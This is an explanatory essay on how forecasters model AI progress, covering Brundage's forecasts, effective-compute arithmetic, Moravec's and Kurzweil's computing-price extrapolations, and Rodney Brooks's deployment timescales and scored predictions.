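# What books, essays, psychology, neuroscience and studies of science can contribute to models of AI progress

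## What a model of AI progress needs, and what other fields can supply

Anyone who predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone relies on a model of AI progress, which is an account of how inputs such as chips, money and researchers turn into AI capability over time. Capability means what AI systems can do, as shown on a stated set of tasks. Some forecasters write their model as equations, but many more never write theirs down. A person who expects slow progress because brains are complicated and a person who expects fast progress because chips keep getting cheaper hold different models, even if neither has put numbers to them. Roboticists, neuroscientists, psychologists, historians and philosophers have written a good deal that contains such models, some of it about science and technology in general.

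In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) observed that people who debated mass unemployment, or an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, each relied on some theory of how AI advances. Hardly anyone specified the theory precisely enough to test its assumptions or extrapolate from it. In surveys, AI researchers gave widely varying dates for human-level AI, and some rejected the concept of "human-level". Brundage, then at a science-policy institute at Arizona State University, searched five existing literatures for ideas that could be used in a model.

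### Brundage's five literatures

The most obvious place to start was work on AI evaluation, where researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Brundage took from this work the idea of a hierarchy, with single tasks at the bottom, broader abilities such as vision in the middle and general intelligence at the top, much as psychologists arrange the factors behind human test scores. He criticized the work as static because it scored systems at one moment, without representing how the field had got there or how fast it was moving. He also objected that researchers usually aimed to spur progress on one benchmark and had little interest in how different benchmarks relate. He considered economists' theories of which jobs machines would take over static too, because each assumed one fixed state of the art.

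Technology forecasting did have a time axis, and Brundage found more in it that he could use directly. Short-term forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts do better than qualitative ones. For AI in particular, model-based forecasts had beaten intuitive ones. Simple exponential curves also fit the history of many technologies surprisingly well, although choosing what to plot, and against what, is hard. The weakness of the AI forecasts in this literature was that they focused too heavily on a single date, the arrival of human-level AI. That date is little use to someone who wants to know which tasks become cheap to automate before it, or in what order.

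The other three sources gave Brundage less. Writers on AI risk, especially Nick Bostrom, offered formulas that relate progress to the effort applied and the difficulty of the problem, but they often started from a system that already matched humans in some domains. Research on natural intelligence in animals, children and adults offered possible benchmarks and hints about which problems might prove hard. Technology roadmaps for robotics set milestones 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, seemingly by intuition, and Brundage knew of no detailed roadmap for AI.

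Brundage then tested the claim about quantitative forecasts by making some himself. In early 2016 he plotted the best scores that any single learning method had reached across several dozen Atari video games, on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a professional game tester. He fitted a straight line and an exponential to the points and forecast a median score of roughly 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. One new DeepMind system scored near the bottom of that range and another near the top. He then extended the trend to forecast 300–500 percent for the end of 2017, with 80 percent confidence, and also made forecasts about other topics, such as speech recognition and the strategy game StarCraft.

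Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of .22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering "50 percent" to everything earns .25, so he barely beat chance. (His sum has twelve terms, including one forecast that he had marked as not counting; without it the score is .21.) The three forecasts he based on the Atari trend lines score .12, while the other eight score .245, which is about chance. Two of those three rest on the same result, so the difference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the forecasting literature would suggest.

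All of his misses were overestimates. He blamed trusting a few bullish experts too much and his own sense of which research areas were "hot". More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress. A forecaster who had learned from 2017 to lower every AI forecast would have done worse in 2025 and 2026.

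Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing AI who helped with the grading, pointed out that the winning Atari system, Ape-X, used far more computation than its predecessors. Ape-X reached a median of 434 percent. The best comparable system running on resources like those of 2016 reached 223 percent, well short of the forecast, so the trend would not have held without the extra computation.

### A simple model

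Bellemare's objection requires two separate quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a result that took 90 units of compute last year takes 30 this year, algorithmic progress is 3× a year. Algorithmic progress comes from research input, the effort put into finding new ideas, which can be measured in researchers, experiments or money.

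Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, defines effective compute in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

Now suppose that a milestone needs G times the effective compute of today's best systems, and that effective compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years it has grown by g^t, so the milestone arrives when g^t = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

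**years to a milestone = log(gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

where the gap is G and the yearly growth is g. With a gap of 1,000,000 and fourfold growth, the answer is about 10 years, since 4^10 is 1,048,576. At tenfold growth it is 6 years. The gap enters only through its logarithm, so a rather bad error there does limited damage: if the true gap is ten times larger, the milestone slips by one year at tenfold growth and by about 20 months at fourfold growth.

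The growth rate is growth in training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, and training compute has been measured much better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. For algorithmic progress, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6×, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. For a gap of 1,000,000, these rates give the following waiting times in years.

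| Algorithmic progress | Training compute grows 5× a year | Training compute grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 6× a year | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 10× a year | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 50× a year | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Multiplying the two rates assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same speed if compute stopped growing, which is doubtful. Brundage noted in 2015 that better hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and that some software advances matter because they make larger amounts of hardware usable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with scale, such as the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The exact share is unreliable because the experiments were small and the results were extrapolated by a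 factor of about 100,000.

The dependence matters a great deal if compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the table's 3.5-year case, if compute growth halves (in logarithms, from 5× to about 2.2× a year) and algorithmic progress continues at 10×, the wait rises to 4.4 years. If algorithmic progress halves too, which would match the proportionality in the paper's model, the wait doubles to 7.1 years.

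Forecasters have built much richer models since Brundage's complaint. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described one in the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It has eight parameters, and its appeal is that it is simpler than the model it came from. The two-number version is even cruder. It is useful because almost any claim about the pace of AI implies a change to one of its parts, and one can then see by how many years the forecast shifts.

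### Four things to look for in a body of writing

Brundage's list of literatures was short. Accounts of how a field advances also appear in popular books by roboticists, think pieces, neuroscience, the philosophy of science, and science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology are shaped by the people and institutions that make them. A work from any of these can help answer one or more of four questions: what drives progress, what shape does the curve have, what is being measured, and what would stop or bend the trend?

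A model includes a driver of progress as part of the growth rate. For example, training compute grows about 5× a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, spending on training rises about 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49×, which multiply to 5.2× (the figures cover different years, so the match is rough). Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending. A writer who thinks the falling price of computing alone sets the pace would use 1.49 in the formula, and closing a gap of 1,000,000 would then take about 35 years.

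Algorithmic progress needs to be broken down in the same way, because the term also covers gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Still, a theory that explains progress only by the invention of better model designs leaves out the larger part of the gain in their experiment.

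The formula also assumes that growth stays constant. Suppose it starts at tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year, and the gap is 1,000,000, or six orders of magnitude. If each year adds 20 percent more orders of magnitude than the year before, closing the gap takes 4.3 years. If each year adds 20 percent fewer, the yearly gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so their total never exceeds 5 and the milestone is never reached. These cases are hard to tell apart from the first two years of data, so a good argument about the shape of the curve is very useful. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of research input yields less progress than the one before, would make the second case more likely; Brundage's 2017 post pointed to the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" on this. Recent evidence favours the first case. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares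 how well rival curves predicted held-out data on four capability metrics. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

The choice of measure determines how large the gap is, and whether there is a definite gap at all. Some of the vagueness is harmless. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that people disagree on whether to count a multiplication followed by an addition as one FLOP or two, but a factor of two in the gap changes the time needed to close it by less than four months at tenfold annual growth. Definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can lie many orders of magnitude apart, and Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a measurement problem in their own model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines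 Update*. They had used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, but concluded that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to such a system. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work.

Even the two leading American laboratories differ over what to track. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems in this later stage of training, and a forecaster who tracked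 only perplexity would miss any gains from it.

If there is reason to expect the trend to break, the model needs a different growth rate from that date on. Epoch AI identifies one possible cause in the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4× a year and contributed roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes another possible cause. The top laboratories have grown their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it, and that cannot go on for long. Suppose compute grows 5× a year for two more years and 2.5× a year after that, with algorithmic progress at 2× a year throughout. Combined growth is then 10× a year for two years,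 which covers a factor of 100, and 5× a year afterward. The remaining factor of 10,000 takes 5.7 years, so the milestone arrives after 7.7 years instead of 6.

Progress can also speed up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the scores. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after that.

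## Moravec's and Kurzweil's books: progress paced by the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote some of the best-known popular books on when machines will match people. Moravec's are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil's include *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Both men estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, plotted how much computing a fixed sum had bought over the past century, and extended the trend to the year when that sum would buy a computer as fast as a brain. In this model, the gap is the speed of a brain divided by the speed of an affordable computer, and the growth rate is the yearly gain in computing per dollar.

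### The retina calculation

Moravec needed a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing. He took it from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and because it does something robot vision programs also do, which is to detect edges and motion. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an excerpt from *Robot*, sets out the steps. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each reports on one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. This gives

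**1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second**

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as densely, a machine needs 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to do the same work.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest. The same excerpt gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12. The two methods differ by a factor of 100, or nearly seven years of progress if computing per dollar doubles annually. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called the retina-to-brain step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges", and later researchers have based their estimates on other features of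 the brain.

Moravec did offer one check on his estimate for a brain, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue matched about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible.

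The estimate had already moved twice. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history.

| When | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | As before | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
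| Mid-1980s (*Mind Children*) | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s (*Robot*) | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

For the 1974 date, Moravec assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, and for the next one he assumed spending like that of the weapons laboratories. Neither materialized. Between the two books he made his target 100 times harder by asking for ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, yet the date hardly moved. He had concluded from new data that computing per dollar was doubling every year instead of every two, and this faster growth roughly offset the harder target.

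The hardware forecast has done well. In an interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, Kurzweil said that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second. David Honigmann gives 48 billion in his review of the book for *The Spectator*. If computing per dollar has since risen 1.49× a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, $1,000 buys between 1 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2026. That reaches Moravec's target a few years early. However, these figures are for chips doing the simple arithmetic that AI relies on, whereas Moravec had in mind a complete general-purpose computer. He also wanted 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. A graphics card in this price range has thousands of times less memory.

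### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998) argues in *Power and Presence* that decades of cheaper computing had done little for AI by 1990 because AI researchers had never received the extra power. By his account, they used supercomputers costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The price of their machines fell a thousandfold, while computing per dollar, doubling every two years or a little faster, rose by roughly as much. A typical AI program therefore still ran at about 1 MIPS, which on Moravec's scale is barely enough for an insect. After 1990 the machines they used stopped getting cheaper, and by 1998 a single program could use 500 MIPS.

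The price of computing therefore determines the pace of progress only if budgets stay constant. Budgets fell for most of AI's early history and have risen steeply in the 2020s.

Moravec's evidence that ability grows with computing power came mainly from his own field. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS a complex gray patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. A thousand MIPS allowed a rough three-dimensional sense of space. He also noticed that the best 1-MIPS programs were hand-crafted, while 100-MIPS programs had so many adjustable parameters that learning from examples worked better than tuning by hand. Text and speech recognition went through the same change.

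### McCarthy's Einsteins

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that the computers of the time were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, found a 1977 version in which McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first and expected the work to take five to 500 years.

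McCarthy's joke rests on a model in which rare ideas drive progress, progress comes in jumps at unpredictable times, and chip prices don't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. His range spans a factor of 100, which is about as wide as someone who believed this should give.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes the disagreement as one between "grind" and "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of routine work (grind) will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, which requires insight. Armstrong and Sotala complain that "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts treat AI as pure grind, usually without showing that it needs no new insight.

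Moravec argued that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of animals that all worked, so engineers could follow the same route without great theories, though theories might help. Evolution does show that a path of small steps exists, but the path may be long. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so engineers who copied its method might need far more computing than it takes to match one brain.

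Grind and insight are also hard to separate. Moravec recounts that in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. If computing can produce insights of that kind, then the supply of insights, for which McCarthy looked to Einsteins, depends partly on the price of computing that Moravec charted.

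### Moravec's paradox and the order of abilities

Moravec's paradox, made famous by *Mind Children*, is the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Early computers did the work of thousands of clerks, but robots of the same era took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks.

Moravec argued that people misjudge how hard tasks are because they go by how much effort the tasks take. Seeing and walking feel effortless because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have given people a huge amount of specialized machinery for them. Arithmetic is a recent skill, and people use tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. The early machines looked clever only because people are so bad at arithmetic. Moravec imagined rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. It would do 10^12 calculations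 a second, a million times as many as a 1-MIPS computer.

This turns the paradox into a forecast of the order in which computers will match human abilities. Moravec compared these abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer power. Arithmetic and rote memorization are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. In the late 1990s he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

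Much of this order has held. Machines beat the world chess champion decades before any machine could tidy an arbitrary kitchen, and in 2026 AI is much further ahead in mathematics than in household work. But Moravec placed both social interaction and hand-eye coordination among the peaks, and AI managed social interaction, at least in writing, well before hand-eye coordination. The rising water in his metaphor represents only computing power, whereas learning systems also need examples. The internet supplied a vast amount of written conversation but very little data on how it feels to grip a cup.

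Moravec's robot forecasts were too early. In 2000 he expected "universal robots" by about 2010, with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS, which owners could program for almost any simple chore. By 2010 an ordinary desktop computer was faster than that, but no such robot was for sale.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil turned the price curve into a general law. As Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, states it, the basic measures of any information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, follow predictable exponential paths that wars and recessions hardly disturb. He gives two reasons. Engineers use the latest technology to build the next, so each gain speeds up the one after it. And when one technology nears its limits, the pressure to replace it draws research into a successor, so that a chain of S-shaped curves adds up to one long exponential.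 Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, is by his count the fifth such stage and won't be the last. (Some scholars of technology see Moore's law as partly the work of an industry that planned around it.)

The first reason implies that the growth rate should increase. According to Kurzweil's *Merging of Mind and Machine* in Scientific American, computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

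The acceleration then stopped. By Honigmann's figures, the computations per second that a dollar bought rose from 12 million in 2005 to 48 billion around 2024, doubling about every 19 months. If the later figure is Kurzweil's own 135 billion, the doubling time is 17 months. In 2010 Kurzweil called the growth "doubly exponential", but he told Science Friday that the curve was an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, which is how ordinary exponential growth looks.

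Dan Luu, a software engineer who examined the records of well-known futurists, thinks Kurzweil could have foreseen this. Chip engineers so widely expected the fast growth of the late 1990s to be temporary that undergraduates heard about it in class. Kurzweil had fitted a curve that bent upward partly because of one very old data point, and he ignored the mechanism behind the growth.

According to a timeline that Computerwoche took from Kurzweil's 2005 book, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. In 2024 it bought 70 to 210 times less, depending on which of the two figures one uses. If the amount grows 1.49× a year, it will reach 10^16 between 2035 and 2037, some 15 years late. Moravec's target was 100 times lower and he allowed two or three decades for it, so his forecast held despite the slowdown that made Kurzweil's wrong.

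Kurzweil's best-known prediction has nevertheless gained acceptance. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, which many experts at first thought absurd but which is an ordinary opinion in 2026. He has also kept 2045 as his date for the "singularity", when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

It is hard to see how the 2029 date follows from the curve, though. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil equated a brain with 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, but in the Science Friday interview he said he had figured on about a trillion (10^12). The lower figure may have been a slip, since he was speaking. But a trillion calculations per second costs less than $8 at 135 billion per dollar, and at the 2005 price it cost about $83,000, which any university could have paid. A forecaster who used that threshold would have expected human-level AI long before 2029. The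 requirement has changed by a factor of 20,000 while the date has stayed the same, so the date must depend on something else, most likely Kurzweil's judgment about how long the software would take. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, reports that the 2024 book describes AI as still lacking memory for long contexts, common sense and social interaction. More calculations per dollar would help mainly with memory.

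### Grading Kurzweil

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years off, which together make 86 percent. He marked 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

Outsiders were much harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the same book's forecasts into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged 42 percent of them true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers judged 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Luu, who used a list of predictions on Wikipedia, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. Volunteers who later graded the forecasts for 2019 found about half of them plainly false.

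Graders scored Kurzweil's predictions from 7 to 86 percent, which suggests that they disagreed about what he had predicted. He counted his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He also counted near misses. Translating telephones were not on sale in June 2009, when critics marked that forecast wrong, but phone apps that did the job appeared within months. The score also depends on how the text is split into predictions. Armstrong's list had one item for intelligent highways, which was false, and another for local roads remaining conventional, which was true and took no foresight. Many of the 147 predictions depend on the same assumption about chips, so together they provide far fewer than 147 independent tests.

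A percentage is therefore less useful than the pattern of hits and misses. One reader of Armstrong's post, who had graded the predictions himself, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. This is odd, because hardware is the predictable part in Kurzweil's theory. His predictions of speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had come true by about 2019, as had his prediction that neural networks would be widely used, which few people would have extrapolated from the methods of 1999.

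### Did hardware suffice?

In 2015, the research group AI Impacts estimated the cost of brain-scale computing under several assumptions, which provides the cleanest test of Moravec's forecast. Under Moravec's assumptions, it was already available for about $3 an hour, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in a companion study of AI timelines. Moravec had written that humanlike machines would make economic sense once they cost less than people. By his numbers, that condition had been met in 2015, since the computing cost less than half the American minimum wage, but nobody had a program that could do a person's job.

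Part of the explanation is that 10^14 operations per second is the speed needed to run a mind, not the amount of computing needed to train one. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023, would take about 3,200 years. Developers finished runs of that size in months by using many thousands of chips at once.

Moravec wrote in 1998 that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from big training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every machine they sold. Yet he also thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. The first idea undermines the second, because if one training run can serve hundreds of millions of users, it is easy to justify spending far more than $20 million on it, as AI companies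 later did. If his model had let budgets respond to this incentive, it would have predicted large-scale training well before the year when computing power equal to a human brain's costs $1,000.

The other part is software, and here McCarthy's argument has some merit. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He pointed out that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and survived outside the laboratory. He thought forecasters who added a delay for the difficulty of software seemed to be guessing, so he put very little weight on hardware extrapolation.

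That goes somewhat too far, because the timing of good software was not random. Learning methods overtook hand-written programs once computers were fast enough to run them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain in efficiency to changes that help mainly at large scale, so a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1985 would have had little evidence that it was any good. Cheaper hardware probably determined when such ideas could be found and tested, but people still had to find them. The price of computing is therefore a reasonable guide to the earliest date a method could work. How long it takes after that depends on research effort and budgets, which Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts do not show.

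### How far to trust an expert's book

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of the date of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Predictors most often put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were speaking in. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers, which became the paper's most quoted result.

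Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was mistaken because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. As a result, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong's corrected figures show real differences between groups. People working specifically on artificial general intelligence placed 54 percent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists and 27 percent for other AI researchers.

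Even after the correction, there is still reason to expect poor judgment. Experts do well at tasks that give them quick and regular feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for experts who present their forecast as a model.

Past forecasts are also a narrower sample than they seem. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in one collection came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one series of interviews. The collectors found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power. Most later experts had heard of Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts, so Muehlhauser warned that similar dates from surveys of these experts were not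 fully independent confirmation.

Some of the most notorious overestimates may be misquotations. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Recent underestimates date back at least to 2022 and 2023, when progress in language models surprised most experts, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

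Moravec's books are more useful than Kurzweil's for testing how a forecast depends on its assumptions, though Kurzweil's date of 2029 may prove more accurate. A reader who doubts Moravec's retina calculation can replace the factor of 100,000 with 1,000, or the $1,000 machine with a $1 billion one, and recalculate the year. Readers can't do this with Kurzweil's date because he never showed which number it depends on.

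## Brooks's dated predictions: progress paced by deployment

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, wrote *Flesh and Machines* (2002), a popular book about a future full of robots. He has since become better known for saying that the future will take longer to arrive than people think. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Many of his doubts concern the work that begins after an invention first functions in a laboratory.

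In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argues that forecasters confuse four processes that run at very different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes far longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads within months. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw were for agents. Software that works well then takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy, as electrification and container shipping did, takes over 50 years of deployment at scale.

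Some of the confusion comes from a gold-rush phase just after an idea starts to work, when major improvements come every six months or so. Anyone who expects whole industries to change at that pace will predict change far too soon.

### Two clocks

These scales amount to a model with one clock for invention and another for diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and households:

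**date of wide use = date of the idea + research time + diffusion time**

If research takes 15 years to turn an idea into a demonstration and diffusion takes another 20, software comes into wide use 35 years after the idea. AI tools that made research ten times as fast would cut that research to 18 months, but wide use would still take another 20 years.

Brooks's own examples look like this. The robot map-making case comes from Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*.

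| Technology | Start | Practical | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1943, first model of a neuron | 2012, image labeling | Early 2020s, language models |
| Unix and Linux | 1969, Unix | About 1984, commercial versions | 2012, when even Microsoft adopted Linux |
| Robot map-making | 1985, a way to correct a robot's drifting position | About 2015 | Mid-2020s |
| Self-driving cars | 1987, a freeway near Munich | 2020s, taxis in a few cities | Not yet |

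The lengths depend a good deal on the starting date. Linux dates from 1991, so it took 21 years to win over Microsoft, while counting from Unix gives 43. The map-making example also gives some support to Moravec. Brooks says that cheap graphics chips, mass-produced for deep learning, finally made his visual method practical at scale. The price of computing therefore determined part of how long his research took.

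Self-driving cars show how far apart the two dates can be. By August 2026 Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. The United States has roughly 260 million cars, by a figure Brooks uses elsewhere. If "widely used" means a tenth of that, the fleet must grow by a factor of 6,500. The formula for years to a milestone gives a date around 2039 if the fleet doubles every year. The total number of Falcon 9 rocket launches grew 38 percent a year for eight years, which Brooks calls a very high rate for a complex technology. At that rate, the taxi fleet would reach the target around 2054. If each taxi replaces ten private cars, the dates become 2036 and 2047. Across these four estimates, wide use comes 49 to 67 years after the demonstration near Munich.

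The early growth may be faster than any of these rates. One estimate put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 in August 2025, so filling the quota of 4,000 would mean a fivefold increase.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, shows why operating a large fleet of driverless cars can be harder than demonstrating a few. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. That procedure had worked during small outages. This time the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A test with a few dozen vehicles would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at once.

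### The predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published three tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most are labeled NET ("no earlier than" a given date), and some are labeled BY (expected by a given year). NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

The eighth update, Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that the predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) added another round of scoring in July. These are some of the results.

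| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, since Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | NET 2032 | Something that "looks and feels like this" existed by January 2025, with human help |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable one NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
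| Conversational agent with long-term context and no repetitive patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |

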